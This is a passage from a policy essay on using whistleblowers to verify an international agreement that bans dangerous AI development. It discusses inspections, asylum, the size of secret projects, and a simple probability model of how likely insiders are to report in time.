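An AI project might offer better corroboration, since workers in several industries would see parts of it. For an undeclared data centre, Baker and colleagues list builders, guards, maintenance crews, chip and energy suppliers, and finance and procurement staff. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) adds electricians and internet providers. An electrician and an AI researcher would know different things and might never have met, so agreement between them would be stronger evidence than agreement between two colleagues. The electrician might know only that a warehouse used a surprising amount of power, but that could still support the researcher's account.

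Tampering with the monitoring hardware would require rarer skills. An academic told Baker and colleagues that the United States has 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, counting graduate students. Verifiers might be able to identify most of the leading ones and offer them a chance to report.

Scher also suggests that at least five employees from different divisions periodically sign a statement that no banned research is under way, so that several people would have to lie to produce a false one. But the employer could choose who signed, and the signers would not be independent witnesses because they all depend on that employer.

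### A recipient with leverage

Taiwan depended so heavily on the United States that the Americans could close its weapons program. MIRI's draft agreement would have the United States and China lead a coalition, and neither has that kind of power over the other. The draft allows for sanctions and, as a last resort, military action. Those threats would be credible against a small country, but carrying them out against a nuclear power could start a catastrophic war.

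Even getting inspectors to the site could be difficult. Under MIRI's draft, credible information can lead to a challenge inspection, in which the host country must open a suspected site within 24 hours. But the agreement's Executive Council, whose initial members would be the United States and China, must first approve the inspection by consensus. The article on inspections makes no exception for inspections of a member's own territory, so either country could apparently block an inspection of its own sites. The related model treaty requires only a majority, which would make blocking harder.

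Governments may also be reluctant to use such a right. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand challenge inspections that the host cannot refuse, but Scher notes that no member has ever requested one.

Insiders would also have reason to hesitate because the technical body that receives their reports must pass everything, unfiltered, to both the American and Chinese governments. The same article requires the body to protect whistleblowers' identities but does not specify which rule takes priority. An engineer would need to know that before reporting either government.

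### Sites to inspect

The Iranian exiles' tip was useful because inspectors could go to Natanz and see the centrifuges. A large data centre would also be hard to explain away, but smaller ones look like ordinary commercial buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden computing power is the part of enforcement most likely to fail as dangerous AI comes to need fewer chips. They cannot rule out hidden facilities with the equivalent of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s when a state actively conceals its sites.

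Other researchers are more optimistic. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes a proposed agreement whose designers think two cooperating countries could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips. If they found that share of the 20.2 million leading AI chips that Epoch AI counted, they would miss about 300,000.

An insider who gave inspectors one accurate address could save them most of the searching needed to find a hidden training run. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* considers a run spread over many small sites. For a 95 percent chance of finding at least one site within two years, inspectors would normally need up to 30,000 inspections a year, about as many as the US workplace safety agency carries out. Even then, they might miss a run of 10^25 operations.

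Inspectors could not follow up every tip, because MIRI's draft limits challenge inspections to 20 per country each year. They would also need to act quickly, because chips leave no trace comparable to the uranium particles at Kalaye Electric. If the chips were gone, an empty room with heavy power cables would look suspicious but prove little. To stop chips from being removed, the draft would let officials watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it during the 24-hour wait before an inspection.

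Some banned research would hardly need a site, since researchers have developed many algorithmic advances on fewer than eight H100s. The evidence would be in code, notes and people's memories. Scher suggests international search warrants for such research, because researchers usually keep records of their ideas and experiments.

### A safe way out

Chang and Pasechnik were safe because foreign governments took them in. US law has precedents for doing this on a larger scale. MIRI's draft cites the CIA Act of 1949, which let the United States admit up to 100 defectors a year with their immediate families. The Soviet Scientists Immigration Act of 1992 offered up to 750 visas to weapons scientists and other high-technology specialists from the former Soviet Union and the Baltic states. The 1992 law is a weaker precedent because it admitted people for their expertise, whether or not they had reported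 anything.

The 1951 Refugee Convention protects people with a "well-founded fear of being persecuted". Governments might have to amend or supplement it to clearly cover persecution for reporting an AI violation.

Asylum in a rival country could also discredit the insider. Many Americans would regard an engineer who fled to China as a defector, whatever the agreement called them. Harack and colleagues suggest permanent sanctuary in a non-aligned country, which would make that accusation less convincing.

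The duty not to retaliate has a weakness, because the government bound by it is already cheating. It could still be useful, since other countries may notice a missing or imprisoned engineer more easily than a hidden training run, and the mistreatment would give them a second violation to pursue.

Staff on a secret project may be unable to travel. The regular visits that Baker and colleagues propose would let staff report without fleeing, but they would then go home to a government that might suspect them.

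### Who would work on a hidden project?

The contributor lists for GPT-4 and the first Gemini models, which date from 2023 and 2024, have 287 and 1,254 names. Later lists show no clear trend. MIRI's draft counts 470 names for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 168 for the Chinese model Kimi K2. It estimates that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, but it also quotes David Luan, who ran an Amazon research lab, as saying in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge computing budget to build a leading model.

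A project of 150 people would be much smaller than most organisations whistleblowers have exposed. The median organisation in Beri and Baker's sample had about 38,000 employees.

AI companies are less secretive than weapons laboratories. Their staff often change jobs, and some write publicly about their former employers. One issue of the AI Whistleblower Initiative's newsletter covered a senior engineer's move from Apple to Meta and a former employee's candid account of OpenAI. A company that broke an agreement would risk being exposed by anyone who left.

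A government could avoid much of this risk by using a small, loyal group and keeping its members away from outsiders. Harack and colleagues add that the government could threaten members' families, or keep people who knew about the violation out of the reporting program. They conclude that whistleblower programs can help in fairly open settings, such as academic research in open societies, but not with militaries or secret government projects.

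Baker and colleagues suggest that verifiers could use publications and social media to check whether a state was sending the right employees, and that any impostor could reveal the deception. But they accept that enough secrecy and loyalty might still defeat the program.

MIRI hopes that people working on a violation would fear superintelligence and want to stop it. Some AI researchers clearly do, but a government could avoid hiring them. Scher guesses that criminalising the research would cut the effort going into it to between 1 and 10 percent of its previous level. The people who carried on would probably be less worried or more loyal than those who stopped.

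They would also be taking part in the violation. Between 20 and 33 percent of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied were complicit in what they reported, so complicity does not always keep people silent. But MIRI's draft does not clearly provide immunity for the violation itself, and an engineer facing prison would have good reason to ask for it.

Automation could further reduce the number of people who know about a secret project. In 2026 the leading AI companies were working to automate their engineers' and researchers' jobs, though people were still important to the work. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring developers to train these systems to report violations. A cheating state could undo that training, but the people who did so would become potential witnesses.

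### The chance of a timely report

A calculation similar to Grimes's shows how much depends on the size of the group and its willingness to speak. Let n be the number of people who know enough to report, p the chance that each of them speaks in a given year, and T the number of years before the cheating state gains a lasting advantage. If they all decide independently,

chance of at least one report = 1 − (1 − p)^(n × T)

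The table assumes that T is two years.

| Chance that each person speaks in a year | 20 people | 150 people | 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.016% | 0.6% | 5% | 27% |
| 0.1% | 4% | 26% | 86% |
| 1% | 33% | 95% | Over 99.9% |

The first row uses the rate for Dimona, assuming a tenth of its employees knew enough to speak. That rate is a rough figure based on a single disclosure. The other two rates are hypothetical. For 150 people to have an even chance of producing a report, each would need a 0.23 percent chance of speaking per year, about fourteen times the Dimona rate. With 20 people, each would need a 1.7 percent chance per year, more than a hundred times the Dimona rate.

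Doubling people's willingness to speak has almost the same effect as doubling the size of the group. Asylum and rewards could therefore make up for a project having fewer people, but only if they made those people much more willing to speak.

These figures don't allow for the time it takes to check a report. Inspectors reached Natanz six months after the exiles' press conference. If checking took up six of the 24 months, the chance in the middle of the table would fall from 26 to 20 percent.

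The assumption of independence also favours the verifiers, because a government vets the whole group. If there were a 50 percent chance that vetting had removed everyone who would ever speak, the 95 percent in the table would fall to 48 percent.

### Deterrence, cost and false reports

A reporting program is cheap, so it could be worth having even if it creates only a modest chance of exposure. It needs an office, investigators and somewhere safe for people to go, while the hardware layers could require devices on millions of chips. A government considering a violation would not know which employee might report it. MIRI includes whistleblowers, along with supplier audits, satellites and inspections, in its answer to the objection that countries would cheat in secret.

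The risk of exposure by insiders could plausibly deter governments from starting secret programs, but it did not stop Israel, Taiwan or the Soviet Union, some of whose programs had thousands of staff. None of those governments faced a treaty body offering asylum and rewards, so a formal whistleblower program might deter more. It would also have to win over insiders discouraged by the example of people such as Vanunu, whose punishment is better known than any insider's successful escape.

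Whistleblowers could strengthen the technical checks as well. Harack and colleagues give an example in which a cheating state has a 20 percent chance of evading one check and a 5 percent chance of evading another. If the checks are independent, its chance of evading both is only 1 percent. A whistleblower program with a 26 percent chance of producing a report would help less, reducing a 20 percent chance of evasion to

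0.20 × 0.74 ≈ 15 percent

The real gain could be smaller, since a small and isolated project would be harder for both satellites and insiders to expose.

False reports are a more serious problem for international inspectors than for a domestic regulator. Baker and colleagues propose paying rewards only after independent confirmation, which should discourage people from inventing stories for money. But this would not stop a government from planting a story to get inspectors into a rival's military site or to use up the inspectors' limited visits.

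*Plan A* lists research priorities for the agreement that Astral Codex Ten describes, including better lie detectors. Such detectors might have exposed Curveball, but Scher points out that scientists have not shown that current polygraphs are reliable for screening. Baker and colleagues do not recommend developing better lie detectors, because governments could abuse them.

Verifiers could also read too much into silence. Suppose other evidence suggested a 10 percent chance that a state was running a secret project with 150 informed staff, each with a 0.1 percent chance of speaking per year. Two years without a report would lower the estimate only to

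(0.10 × 0.74) ÷ (0.10 × 0.74 + 0.90) ≈ 7.6 percent
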